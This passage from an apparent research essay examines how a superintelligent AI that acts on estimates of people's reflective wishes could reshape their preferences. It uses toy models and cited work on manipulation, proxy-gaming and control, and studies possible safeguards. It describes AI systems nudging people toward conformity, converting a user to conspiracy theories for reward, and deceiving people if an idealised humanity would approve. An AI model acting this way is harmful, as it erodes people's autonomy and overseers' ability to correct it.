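3. The AI reads their views and estimates what they would want after more reflection.
4. It acts on that estimate, which changes the world people live in.

It would then return to the first step with people whom the previous round had changed.

The AI could affect the outcome at each step without meaning to. When it informs people, it must choose which facts to mention first. When it estimates their considered views, it must decide how much more reflection to assume. Its actions also teach people what to value, as guaranteed jobs may have done in East Germany. If it slightly slants people's opinions in one round, it will count the slanted opinions as their own in the next.

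The AI would not solve the problem by predicting what people would conclude on reflection instead of waiting for them to reflect. It would still have to choose the order in which a simulated Fred hears the arguments, and the real Fred could not interrupt.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look ahead to what people would later value, but he noticed that its own output would be one of the major forces shaping that future. He was still working out how to avoid "an infinite recursion". Using only the views people held at the start would avoid the recursion, but it would bind everyone born later to those views. He pointed out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he doubted that earlier generations should have a veto.

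More recent writers disagree about whether such a loop is a defect. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) treats it as a goal and proposes that human values should evolve together with AI systems over repeated rounds. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) warns that a system that optimises alone may respond to disagreement by forcing or nudging people to conform. It adds that researchers still know little about how far AI agents can reshape preferences, and cites clinical reports of delusions linked to long conversations with language models.

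The same paper discusses what happens when a system optimises for a measurable proxy and the proxy diverges from the system's real goal. This could easily happen here, because whether people agree with a policy is much easier to measure than whether they have considered it well. An AI that aims for agreement can get it by finding policies that people want or by making people easier to please.

### An illustration with invented numbers

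To see what difference a rival could make, suppose opinion on some question starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. In every round, each shaper moves opinion 2 per cent of the way towards its own position. A shaper at 80 therefore raises opinion by 0.8 points in the first round, and a shaper at 20 lowers it by 0.4.

| Shapers' positions | Where opinion settles | Rounds to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
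| 20 and 80 | 50 | about 17 |
| 70 and 80 | 75 | about 17 |
| 80 alone | 80 | about 34 |

If the shaper at 80 loses a rival at 70, opinion ends up 5 points higher than it otherwise would. If it loses a rival at 20, the difference is 30 points. The loss of a rival therefore changes opinion more the further apart the two shapers were. But the balanced pair, at 80 and 20, would bring opinion to 50 whether it started at 5 or 95, because 50 is halfway between them, so even their rivalry does not preserve the view people started with.

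Rivals who mostly agree also shift opinion faster than either would alone, which is the radicals' complaint about elites who share an assumption. After 34 rounds, the shapers at 70 and 80 have brought opinion to about 66, while the lone shaper has brought it only to 60 and overtakes them only at about round 97.

A weaker rival can still make a difference. If the rival at 20 closes only 0.5 per cent of the distance per round, opinion settles at 68 instead of 80. But if the rival is a hundred times weaker than the shaper at 80, opinion settles above 79. Human newspapers and parties could survive under a superintelligent authority and still have almost no effect on where opinion settles.

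The calculation leaves out any tendency for people to return to their earlier views, as they did in the months after talking to a persuasive AI. If they also move 1 per cent of the way back towards 40 in each round, a lone shaper at 80 moves them only to about 67. The sceptics would expect a stronger pull back.

The calculation also assumes the AI has a fixed position, although an AI that defers to people should not have one. Suppose instead that it always judges that people would be 10 points higher if they thought for longer, and presents the question accordingly. Opinion then rises by 0.2 points a round, passes 80 after 200 rounds and keeps rising, even though the AI is never more than 10 points ahead of the people it follows. An equally strong rival at 20 would stop this drift, but opinion would settle at 30, below where people started.

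### When a shaper needs a majority

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models elites who choose strategically where to move public opinion. In the model, a single elite needs majority support to enact either of two policies, and its preference between them varies at random from one period to the next. Moving a large part of the public takes disproportionately more resources than moving a small part. The elite therefore never moves opinion away from an even split, and when it intervenes it usually moves opinion closer to one. If the public is divided 50–50, the elite has to win over only a handful of people whenever it changes its mind, whereas a 90 per cent majority would take far more resources to reverse. Opinion reaches an even split sooner when persuasion takes fewer resources.

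Kunievsky then lets two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An even split is now risky for whoever is in office, because the rival can easily overturn it. The elite may therefore build a majority just large enough that reversing it would not be worth the cost. Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to each elite, and that moving a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*². Reducing a 70 per cent majority to half means moving 20 per cent of the public, which costs exactly 1, so in a two-period game that majority is safe. If better technology cuts the cost to 6.25*x*², only a 90 per cent majority is safe. If the cost falls to *x*², no majority is safe, because reducing even unanimous support to half costs only 0.25. In Kunievsky's longer simulations, when persuasion costs this little, two elites return to an even split, as a single elite does.

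Rivalry therefore affects where elites push opinion, but no elite leaves opinion alone for the public's sake. When persuasion takes very few resources, losing a rival changes the final distribution of opinion only a little, but it changes policy a lot, because a single elite always gets the policy it wants while two elites have to take turns.

Kunievsky's results hold even if elites are unselfish. A single elite trying to enact whatever is best for everyone would still gain from keeping the public divided. An AI that only did what people already wanted would have no reason to divide them. But an AI that acted on its estimate of their considered view would have a reason if that estimate differed from their present opinion, as in Fred's case, and it needed their agreement to act. Kunievsky's model is theoretical and covers one question at a time. It also gives the elite in power much more influence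 over opinion than its opponent, so it does not show what happens when two sides argue at once.

### If rivals never protected basic beliefs

The argument that little would be lost starts from the radical critics. If Lindblom was right that parties do not compete on grand issues, then voters had no protection on those issues, and an authority that taught the beliefs the parties share would not be removing any. In the illustration, this corresponds to losing a rival at 70.

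The critics would also deny that people's opinions were their own before the AI began to influence them. Parties, employers and schools had already influenced those opinions, so comparing the AI's influence with a free public opinion would make the past look better than it was. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that systems which structure how people interact are never neutral, and cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take existing preferences at face value where power is unequal. On the critics' view, one influence would replace several, and people who were content with the earlier arrangement need a reason to object to the new one.

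This argument is strong for beliefs that all the elites shared. But elites have often stopped agreeing, as they did over Vietnam, and then someone prominent has a reason to argue the other side. If the AI began with the beliefs of 2026 and nobody could effectively challenge them, a temporary agreement might become permanent. Also, most of what governments do concerns Lindblom's secondary issues, such as wages, hospitals and pollution rules, and on those issues the loss would resemble losing a rival at 20.

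### If past shaping was only partial

The case for a large loss begins with the limited success of past attempts to shape what citizens want. Even China's new textbooks had only a moderate effect, and people could usually talk privately, which Scott thought helped them keep their own judgement. An AI that took part in most conversations would leave people less private conversation than any past government did, even if spying was not its purpose.

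Past rulers also needed people's cooperation. Lukes quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who argued that power belongs to a group and vanishes when the group withdraws its support, and who cited James Madison's remark that "all governments rest on opinion". El Karouni (2008) explains in *Economy, order and social control* that even a party that rules by force has to pay for police, courts and prisons, and depends on an army that may turn against it. An AI with final power to act might not need anyone's cooperation. If people changed their minds about it, only its mandate to follow their views would oblige it to respond.

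The most lasting loss might be the ability to make comparisons. A researcher could learn something about US Steel's power because East Chicago was next door, and Beijing students could read what their government left out. If one AI informed everybody, people could compare themselves only with those who lived before it. Within a few generations nobody would remember that time, and people would probably learn about it from the AI.

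This argument assumes that the AI would use much of its influence. It might instead only answer factual questions, in which case opinion might be more independent than it is now. But Lukes treats power as a capacity, so people would still depend on the AI's continued restraint. If it gradually became less restrained, they would find it hard to notice.

### If one shaper could do better

A single shaper might also be an improvement. It is hard to hold anybody responsible, as Lukes wanted to, when hundreds of newspapers, schools and companies pass on the same assumption. With one AI, people would know whose influence to examine. Its builders could give it better motives than its predecessors had. It would not need advertising revenue or votes, and it could tell viewers of Fox News and CNN what each channel had left out.

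Societies already shape wants on purpose and often approve of it. *Constructive Alignment* cites Aristotle, who thought moral education should train desire through habit, and democratic theorists who want institutions to teach fairness, tolerance and self-control. Bioethicists distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those that result from coercion or illness. If Lindblom was right that one-sided messages damaged people's ability to think about politics, an AI that helped them reason could make their wants more their own.

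This hope fits the sociologist Talcott Parsons's definition of power, which Lukes reports as the capacity to get people to meet obligations that serve collective goals. On this view, justified trust could let leaders achieve things that everyone wants, much as bank credit can expand an economy. Anthony Giddens objected that Parsons took the collective goals for granted, when they may result from conflicts between parties with unequal power. The objection is more serious for a superintelligent AI, because it would have a greater advantage in influencing the goals than any party to an earlier conflict had.

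Knowing who is responsible is also not enough to hold them to account. Everyone in Gary knew which company dominated the town, but the air stayed polluted. Voters punish a government by electing someone else, usually after journalists or opponents have told them what it did wrong. People who relied on the AI for information about the AI would have more trouble holding it to account, even if it recorded its decisions carefully.

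Good intentions would not guarantee honesty either. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, points out that an AI following Yudkowsky's design would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve. It therefore proposes making honesty a limit that not even people's idealised wishes could override. Under that limit the AI could not lie, but it could still choose which truths to tell.

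### Power in someone's own interests

Suppose the AI bans private cars from city centres because it predicts that residents will come to prefer this. They object at first, but most approve ten years later. To guard against a "paternalist licence for tyranny", Lukes would count their approval only if they gave it independently of the AI. Their approval isn't independent if the AI has told them most of what they know about traffic, air quality and life in other cities. They may have discovered that they like quiet streets or simply accepted what the AI said about them. Lukes's safeguard is therefore hardest to apply when the authority shaping people's preferences is most powerful.

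Yudkowsky's design also allows for the alternative that attracted Lukes, a real interest in one's own autonomy. One way Yudkowsky considers helping Fred is to let him open the wrong box and learn to choose more carefully. An AI might conclude that people want to make many of their own mistakes, but it would also decide which mistakes to let them make.

Yudkowsky thought that no human being should overrule another about what that person really wants. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition. Yudkowsky's reasons were that people predict each other badly and have evolved a strong tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He thought different precautions applied to a superintelligent AI, which might have neither fault. That is reasonable if the AI's predictions are accurate. But Fred's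 protest is some of the best evidence that they are not, and an AI that can set it aside, or talk Fred out of it, loses that evidence.

### Rule by teaching

According to *Preceptoral Politics, Yeoman Democracy and the Enabling State* (1988), Lindblom distinguished the exchange relations of markets and the authority relations of states from "preceptoral" relations, which are those of teachers to pupils, advertisers to consumers and indoctrinators to the indoctrinated. A preceptoral regime would in principle govern by persuasion and education, without markets or coercion. His examples were Cuba and Mao's China, though he treated them with considerable scepticism.

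China even had a version of the loop. In *Some Questions Concerning Methods of Leadership*, Mao (1943) told Communist officials to combine the leadership with the masses. Under what became known as the mass line, officials gathered people's scattered ideas, turned them into a policy, explained it until people adopted it as their own, and then began again.

El Karouni concludes that Maoist order rested mainly on education, persuasion and indoctrination, but the party also won over peasants by promising them land, and it made wide use of physical force. It needed people at least to stay silent, whether out of loyalty or resignation. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party and then punished many of those who offered it, which gave everyone else a good reason to keep quiet. During the Great Leap Forward, which began the following year, ideological enthusiasm replaced economic incentives. Local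 officials exaggerated their harvests because their superiors wanted to hear of large ones, and tens of millions of people starved. A superintelligent AI would presumably know how much grain there was, but it might still have difficulty learning what people thought of it if they had come to fear it or to share its expectations.

Force is also not a reliable sign of how much a regime shapes people's beliefs. *The Ideological Commissar and the Institutionalization of Indoctrination* (Aligica, 2022) draws on the economist Peter Bernholz, who studied regimes founded on values they regard as absolutely true and more important than anything else. Such a regime tries to convert the people it can and suppresses the rest. Once nearly everybody believes, it no longer needs mass coercion and becomes what Bernholz calls a mature ideocracy. A very persuasive AI might reach that condition without prisons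 or camps, which would be far less cruel but would leave fewer signs that people's beliefs had been shaped. An AI designed to defer to people is meant to avoid imposing fixed values, but it could treat its own estimate of their considered wishes much as these regimes treat their values.

In a 1978 review of Lindblom's book for The New York Review of Books, the political theorist Michael Walzer explained why he preferred democracy to communism. Communist rulers claimed to know the correct position and believed that people's interests would ultimately harmonise. Liberal democracies let people bargain because they assume that nobody has such knowledge and that interests conflict. A superintelligent AI would weaken the first assumption, because it might know which policies work. It would weaken the second less. When a new machine makes a factory's workers redundant, someone has to bear the loss,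 and knowing more does not by itself settle who that will be.

Walzer thought Lindblom was naive about preceptoral rule. Lindblom had recognised that control over the means of persuasion is power when advertisers or propagandists have it, so he could not also treat persuasion as an alternative to power. The same objection applies to the view that an AI would not be ruling people if it only informed and persuaded them. The objection does not show that such power would be harmful, since teachers have power over their pupils and often use it well. But pupils leave school, meet other teachers and can find out that the first one misled them, whereas people under a permanent preceptoral authority without rivals would have the same teacher all their lives.

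## Possible substitutes for rivals, tested against the critiques

The simplest way to keep a single authority from shaping what citizens want throughout their lives is to have several. *Positive Alignment*, for example, plans for many AI systems with different goals. If two equally capable systems disagreed, each could expose the other's errors. People who heard both would be like Chong and Druckman's participants, whose opinions hardly moved when they read strong arguments on both sides.

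### Several AIs that may think alike

Lindblom would ask what the AI systems disagreed about. In the 2000 interview published by Social Science Works, he complained that companies and politicians offered no real alternatives because their messages overlapped. AI systems' messages could overlap too, since their makers train them with similar methods and on much of the same text.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how similar different models' answers are. They collected 100 questions with no single right answer from real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer every question 50 times. They then used software to score how close two answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Among the 25 models they report on in detail, answers from different models to the same question scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, depending on the pair. Answers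 to unrelated questions scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may add less variety than people expect.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found these scores less alarming than they look. Two answers to the same question typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, because they shared a topic and a style. But pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remained. Jiang and colleagues had also found that the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight models on average. That number would be 1 if each model answered distinctively, and about 22 if the models' answers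 were indistinguishable.

Neither study shows whether the models are more alike than people are. When the models in the original data were asked for a metaphor involving time, 90 per cent of their answers used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and they might give that answer just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of them.

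Metaphors are also a poor guide to models' politics, where the evidence is mixed. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3 per cent of models in the libertarian-left quarter of a political compass test. It also cites research in which Chinese models favoured centralised government and Western models favoured liberal democracy. The first result fits poorly with a simple version of Lindblom's argument, because large companies built many of these models and he expected companies to spread beliefs that suit business. But models that all lean left would still give people little help in questioning the beliefs those models share. The second result is more encouraging for the proposal, because the models disagreed about how a country should be governed, which is close to a grand issue. For citizens to benefit, though, they would have to be able to consult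 both kinds of model and want to do so.

Different models can also decline to discuss the same subjects. The same paper cites a finding that Google's Bard refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but 19 per cent of those asked in English. If every system avoided the same subject, that subject could stay off the agenda, as air pollution did in Gary.

Several AIs would therefore preserve competition on the issues that divide them, but on the rest they could repeat Lindblom's circularity, in which citizens ask only for what elites wish to give. Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, though the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. But the students in Beijing showed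 that people who don't know what they are missing rarely ask for it.

A good test would check whether any widely used model, unprompted, produces arguments against the assumptions in other models' answers on Lindblom's list of grand issues. Researchers would then need to find out whether those arguments change anyone's mind. Gramsci would probably not expect companies to supply the missing challenger. A model that a trade union trains and controls might be the modern equivalent of a challenger's own intellectuals, but few people would notice it unless it were nearly as capable as the others.

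### Barring the powerful from advocacy

Another approach leaves the authority without rivals but limits what it may do to people's opinions. Lindblom wanted the law to limit companies in this way. He argued in the interview that companies have no vote and can function without a right to support campaigns, spread political opinions or fund research, education and the arts. He saw no reason to think market economies would collapse even if companies could not advertise their products. The equivalent rule for a governing AI would forbid it to take sides on any question it asks people to decide.

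Outsiders could check such a rule fairly easily by searching the AI's answers for recommendations. But Lindblom thought most of business's message reached people indirectly, and an AI that never argued for anything might still have the influence of a trusted news commentator.

Gramsci's point that factory owners gained trust by running production is another reason for doubt. People who watch an AI run hospitals and power stations well may come to share its assumptions about many other things, even if it never defends them.

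A rule against lying would leave much of an AI's influence in place. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as inaccurate ones. Limiting the AI to human length and speed made it less persuasive, but it also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100.

The way a question is worded can affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* describes experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when told the chance of survival than when told the equivalent chance of death. An AI that asks the public about a treatment has to choose one description, or give both and choose which comes first.

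### An AI that gains nothing from changing minds

If an AI cannot inform people without influencing them, its builders might at least make sure that it gains nothing from the influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why ordinary training can fail to do this. In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them, so the AI loses 100 points for the first one it shows him. But seeing it makes him a believer, and the AI gains 100 points for each one after that. An AI that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, scoring each round by what he wants at the time, will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

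Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals an AI could have when people's preferences change, and found faults in all of them. An AI that cares only about the present moment may still offer clickbait, because people enjoy it before they regret it. An AI that aims for approval at the end has even more reason to change people's minds along the way. The strictest goal lets the AI act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. That protects Bob but leaves the AI with nothing it may do for him. Yet on Lukes's account, US Steel had influence in Gary even when it did nothing, and so would a government.

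They also note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For example, Bob might be a boy who hates piano lessons until he learns to play. The mathematics can't distinguish manipulation from education, so someone still has to judge which changes are good.

*Constructive Alignment* considers it implausible to prevent all influence on people's preferences, and proposes a budget for it instead. Designers would compare people's preferences with those they would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They would limit both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. Under the second limit, a one-point change lasting 100 rounds uses as much of the budget as a ten-point change lasting ten rounds, so an AI that permanently cured people of a mild prejudice could use more of its budget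 than one that caused a brief panic. A bigger problem is that nobody could observe the baseline after decades of government by AI. The AI would have to estimate what people would have wanted without it, and outsiders could not independently check the estimate.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that only makes predictions. Developers would train it on a fixed dataset and never reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after people acted on its answers. Most of the data would take the form "this person said X" rather than "X", so the AI would not treat a claim as true just because many people repeated it. This partly answers Lindblom, who thought even elites came to believe the messages they all repeated. But it helps only with claims that are true or false, and Bengio and colleagues do not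 promise that the AI would answer moral questions correctly.

Training of this kind would give the AI no reason to convert Bob, but its answers could still change what people want. Suppose people tend to adopt the view they expect most others to reach, and the AI publishes a forecast of what the public will think of a policy after reflection. A forecast of 70 per cent approval and a forecast of 30 per cent might each come true if the AI published it, so the AI can't choose between them on honesty alone. In the proposed design, separate code would choose the forecast by explicit criteria that people can audit, but the people who wrote the criteria would have a great deal of power over public opinion.

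Later versions of the AI could also learn from people whom earlier versions had influenced, so each version could help shape the views that the next one follows. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees would hold if several such predictors interacted, which matters to anyone hoping to combine this design with rival AIs.

A disinterested AI would have one less motive for manipulation, but this would not satisfy Lukes, who thinks people can exercise power without intending to or knowing that they do. To test whether such limits work, researchers would have to study the people as well as the system. They could randomly vary how much people consult the AI and the order in which it presents the facts, then track participants' opinions for years. If the limits work, people who consult the AI often should not drift towards what it had predicted they would think. The study would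 also need some people who hardly use the AI.

### Places the authority cannot enter

Scott and Gramsci did not write about AI, but both their accounts support protecting places that the authority doesn't control. For Scott, people need somewhere to talk without the powerful listening. Gramsci's war of position, the slow work of building consent in civil society, also needs schools, newspapers and organisers. Under a superintelligent authority, this might mean protecting meeting places and networks with no AI in them, along with unions, churches and universities that the AI could neither run nor fund.

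Such places would let people discover that others share their doubts, which made a great difference to Milgram's volunteers. People could also develop a proposal there before the AI comments on it.

But people would bring the AI's influence in with them, including what they had learned at school. They may also have little interest in discussing politics. In the interview with Lindblom, Hans Blokland mentioned the sociologist Alan Wolfe's research on middle-class American suburbs. Wolfe found people who were fairly open-minded about family life and race but had lost interest in anything beyond their immediate surroundings. Lindblom replied that society was partly responsible for this indifference, since American schools taught children to vote but otherwise to avoid politics as a dirty business. If he was right, protected places would do little good unless people also learned to use them,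 and the AI might well be in charge of teaching them.

Keeping the AI out would not keep out other forms of power. A preacher or a husband could dominate a small community more easily if no outsider could see in.

It is also unclear who could guarantee these places. Unlike slave owners, a superintelligent AI might be able to watch everywhere, and the places would then last only as long as it left them alone. A legal guarantee might protect them as little as parliamentary immunity protected Gramsci. If people could force the AI to stay out, it would no longer have final power to act. Before it took power, its builders might instead design it with a restriction on entering these places that it could not alter. But later generations would still need to know whether the restriction was working, and they might have to rely on the AI to tell them.

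The best evidence that protected places worked would be an association that opposed the authority on something important, attracted new members and survived. Researchers could also compare anonymous votes in these places with what the same people told the AI. If neither showed disagreement, people might be content, or they might be quiet for the reasons Gaventa identified in the Clear Fork Valley.

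### Earlier views and separate communities

A fixed reference point would give people something to compare the AI's influence with. It could be a record of what people thought before the AI took power, or a set of communities that the AI agreed not to influence.

The AI could treat the record as an instruction and serve the views people held at the start. Carroll and colleagues show how badly this can go. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI records his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses his belief, it will convert him back. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system closely tied to people's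 past preferences will suit them less and less as the world changes.

Lindblom would say that most voters today are in Bob's position, because elites shaped their views before anyone recorded them. Carroll and colleagues also considered using the preferences people would have developed without the AI. Those preferences could change, but employers, parties and schools would still influence them. *Constructive Alignment* admits that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. If an AI had recorded what Victorian women wanted and bound itself to that, it would have preserved much of what men had taught them.

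These objections are strong against obeying the record but much weaker against consulting it. Like East Chicago in the comparison with Gary, the public of 2026 would need to be independent only of the power in question, not of all influence. If the public of 2060 disagreed with it about private property, the record could not show who was right, but it would give people a reason to ask what had changed public opinion. The record could not show what people in 2026 would have thought about questions nobody had yet asked.

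Separate communities could answer new questions, but the people who volunteered for them would probably distrust the AI already, so their opinions would differ from everyone else's even if the AI had no influence. They might miss out on better medicine and teaching, and their children would not have chosen to live apart. The AI's policies would still affect them through prices, laws and the weather. Keeping the communities separate might also be hard, given that Schaeffer and colleagues could not be confident of getting human answers to a three-question survey.

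A less demanding method would borrow from the staggered introduction of China's new textbooks. The AI could stop advising people in a few regions, chosen by lot, for several years at a time. This would show whether opinions changed when the AI said less, although everyone studied would already have been influenced by it. If opinions did change, people might be returning to views of their own or forgetting what they had learned. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could present the AI's arguments alongside the best replies and see which views people kept. The AI would be a poor choice to pick the regions, write the replies or analyse the results, so some people would have to remain able to do this work without its help.
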